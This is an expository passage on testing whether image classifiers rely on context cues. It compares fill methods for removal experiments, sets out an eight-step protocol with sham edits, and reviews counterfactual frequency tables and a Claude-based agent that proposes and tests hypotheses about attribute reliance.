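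Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, avoid depending on a single fill by defining removal as an average:

S(x without region r) = average over plausible fills of S(rest of x, fill)

Researchers removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and filled the gaps in different ways. Removing pixels at random shouldn't hide the object. The classifier's probability for the correct class stayed higher when the gaps were filled by either of two trained inpainting networks than when they were filled with blur, noise or the average colour, which suggests that the simpler fills themselves disrupt the classifier more.

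They also drew heatmaps with each fill and scored them on a measure that is lower, and so better, when the heatmap picks out a small region the classifier can still recognise. The score was 0.836 with the average colour, 0.766 with blur and −0.021 with their best inpainter. That inpainter had the highest error of the six fills at locating objects, at 57.0% compared with 46.7% to 53.1% for the others. This needn't count against it, as with other fine-grained maps. The fill affects the heatmap itself as well as the edits used to check it.

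Averaging over plausible fills measures something slightly different from context reliance. If a photograph shows a racket in mid-air next to a person-shaped hole, the most plausible fill is another person. The average then measures how much the classifier relies on seeing this particular person, rather than how it would respond if nobody were there. A removal test needs a fill that is both plausible and free of the cue.

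Inpainting can also fail when the hole is large. When Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainter to fill in everything around a bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. Making the object-only version therefore usually requires compositing, or pasting the object onto another photograph, which has the problems already seen in ImageNet-9.

Natural photographs without the cue avoid editing marks but, like the car-free streets, may differ in other ways. Each replacement thus has its own confounds:

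| Replacement | Main confounds | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Grey or black | Visible outline; unfamiliar pattern | A quick first count |
| Blur | Colours and rough shape remain | Testing the effect of fine detail |
| Inpainting | Redrawn cue; damage to neighbouring objects | Removing one small or medium-sized object |
| Compositing | Cut edges; evidence in the new background | Showing the object without its context |
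| Dropped tokens | Shape of the gap; works only for transformers | Checking results from a painted fill |
| Natural photographs | Different scenes, angles and lighting | Confirming a result from edited pictures |

Agreement between several replacements is therefore much better evidence than a large effect with any one of them.

### A protocol

The protocol below combines steps from published studies with new proposals that still need testing. Its example is the racket classifier, with the person as the context.

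1. *Name the class, the cue and the smallest effect that matters.* This could be a drop of 0.10 in the probability of "tennis racket" when the person disappears. Naming a pair of objects comes from SPIRE. Fixing the smallest relevant effect for each photograph in advance is a new proposal.
2. *Make the four versions of every photograph.* The four groups come from Plumb and colleagues. The proposed addition is to record the score of each version and compute object reliance, context reliance and the interaction.
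3. *Add a sham edit of equal size.* For every removal, fill an area of the same size and shape that contains neither the racket nor the person, at a similar distance from the racket. Shetty and colleagues did this for a few pictures. Doing it for every picture and subtracting the effect is new.
4. *Repeat the edits with several fills.* The results of Chang and colleagues and of Jain and colleagues justify this step. A new requirement is to report every fill separately, since an average could hide a disagreement between them.
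5. *Check the result on natural photographs.* Plumb and colleagues and Shetty and colleagues both did this.
6. *Include classifiers known to use and not to use the cue.* Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts for this purpose, and the two BAM classifiers follow a similar logic. Both control classifiers should have the same design as the one under test, and the removal test should give the expected answer for each.
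7. *Write down the conclusion from each heatmap before running the edits.* This is a new proposal. One possible rule is that the person counts as important if the average heat there is at least twice the average over the whole picture. One would choose the threshold on separate photographs. Without a fixed rule, somebody who already knows the result can easily find support for it in an ambiguous map.
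8. *Report missed cues, false alarms and intervals.* Adebayo and colleagues measured both kinds of error. The intervals should come from resampling whole photographs, because the edited copies of one photograph aren't independent. Applying this to the four versions is a proposal.

With a sham edit, the corrected context reliance has a simple form. The ordinary reliance is S(both) − S(object only), and the effect of the sham is S(both) − S(sham). Subtracting one from the other leaves

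corrected context reliance = S(sham) − S(object only)

If the classifier scores the original 0.90, the sham 0.82 and the version without the person 0.30, the corrected reliance is 0.52 (0.82 − 0.30) instead of 0.60 (0.90 − 0.30). The correction may be slightly too large, because the sham also hides part of the court that the classifier might use.

The version with neither cue has two filled holes, which can affect the interaction. Suppose one hole alone lowers the score by 0.09, regardless of what it replaced. If two holes lower it by 0.18, the damage cancels out of the interaction, because 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0. But if the second hole does no further damage, a false interaction of 0.09 remains. One can check for this with a sham copy with two holes.

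A made-up result shows why step 8 asks for both kinds of error. Suppose that the edits, after correction, show that the person matters in 120 of 200 photographs:

| | Person matters | Person does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap marks the person | 72 | 48 |
| Heatmap does not mark the person | 48 | 32 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

The heatmap did no better than guessing. It marked the person in 60% of the photographs where the person mattered (95% interval 51% to 68%) and in 60% of those where the person didn't matter (49% to 70%), which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.4. Reporting only the first rate would make the heatmap sound moderately useful. The difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a study of this size would miss a modest real benefit.

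### Running the tests at scale

Somebody still has to name the cue, and nobody can do this by hand for every class and object. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, let a segmentation model supply the candidates. It divides each photograph into labelled regions, such as "rock" or "person". A program then edits one region at a time, runs the classifier again, and adds up the changed answers for each label:

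CoF(l) = number of regions labelled l whose editing changes the classifier's answer

They applied this to a network that recognises actions such as climbing and diving. It was right on 99.4% of the training pictures, where all climbing takes place on natural rock, but on only 21.4% of test pictures with different settings. Of the edits that changed the network's answer for climbing pictures, 46.2% blurred a rock and 11.7% blurred a tree, which fits the known bias in the training data. But the rock figure is a share of all successful edits to these pictures, so it partly reflects how common and how large the rocks are.

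The study used an image generator to replace water with grass in ImageNet's rowing boat images. This changed a ResNet-50's answer for 68.8% of the regions labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". The generator sometimes altered the faces of people in the boats or wrote text across the grass. The study had no control that replaced the water with different water, which would have shown how much of the effect came from such damage.

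Their hardest test had a planted cue. They added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures used to train a classifier for horses and zebras. Removing a watermark changed the answer in only 1.2% of all pictures, which placed it seventh in the table, behind trees, grass and even fences. The researchers therefore also calculated how often an edit changed the answer when the region was present:

| Region | Answer changed, among pictures with the region |
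|---|---|
| Watermark | 24.5% |
| Banner | 23.8% |
| Rock | 21.7% |
| Sand | 21.2% |
| Tree | 16.3% |

The watermark now comes first, but by less than one percentage point. Anyone who didn't know about it would have had as much reason to suspect banners. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers inpainted the watermarks and blurred the other regions. And they had to prompt the segmentation model for watermarks by name, so this test couldn't have revealed a cue that nobody suspected.

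An automated agent can propose cues that aren't on any list. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. The agent writes small programs that generate or edit pictures, run the classifier on them and compare the scores. To test a hypothesis, such as that a vase detector relies on flowers, it generates new pictures of vases with and without flowers. If the scores don't differ as predicted, it revises the hypothesis and starts again, up to ten times. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

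Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with known reliances. Each consists of an object detector and a second model that checks for some attribute, such as a beach in the background, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of revision, and better than descriptions from three simpler automated methods. They were less accurate for unusual reliances, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man, perhaps because the language model is biased toward more familiar patterns. The benchmark is also easier because its models apply a clean rule outside the detector, while a real network may mix object and context in the same features.

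The agent also hypothesised that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that YOLOv8, a detector for road scenes, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Newly generated images supported both hypotheses. But a generated teacher in a classroom and one elsewhere may also differ in clothes, pose and lighting. Removing only the crosswalk from photographs of pedestrians, with a sham edit for comparison, would be a stronger test.

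Ten other models relied on two attributes each. The agent identified both attributes in four of the five models that needed them together, but in only one of the five for which either was enough. Li and colleagues suspect that it stopped after finding one, and the self-check makes this likely. If a bench detector responds to benches that are either wooden or on a beach, and the agent has found only the wood, the benches it generates without wood will rarely be on a beach. They will therefore get low scores, which seem to confirm the incomplete hypothesis. Testing wood and beach in all four combinations would expose the mistake if the beach was among the agent's candidates.
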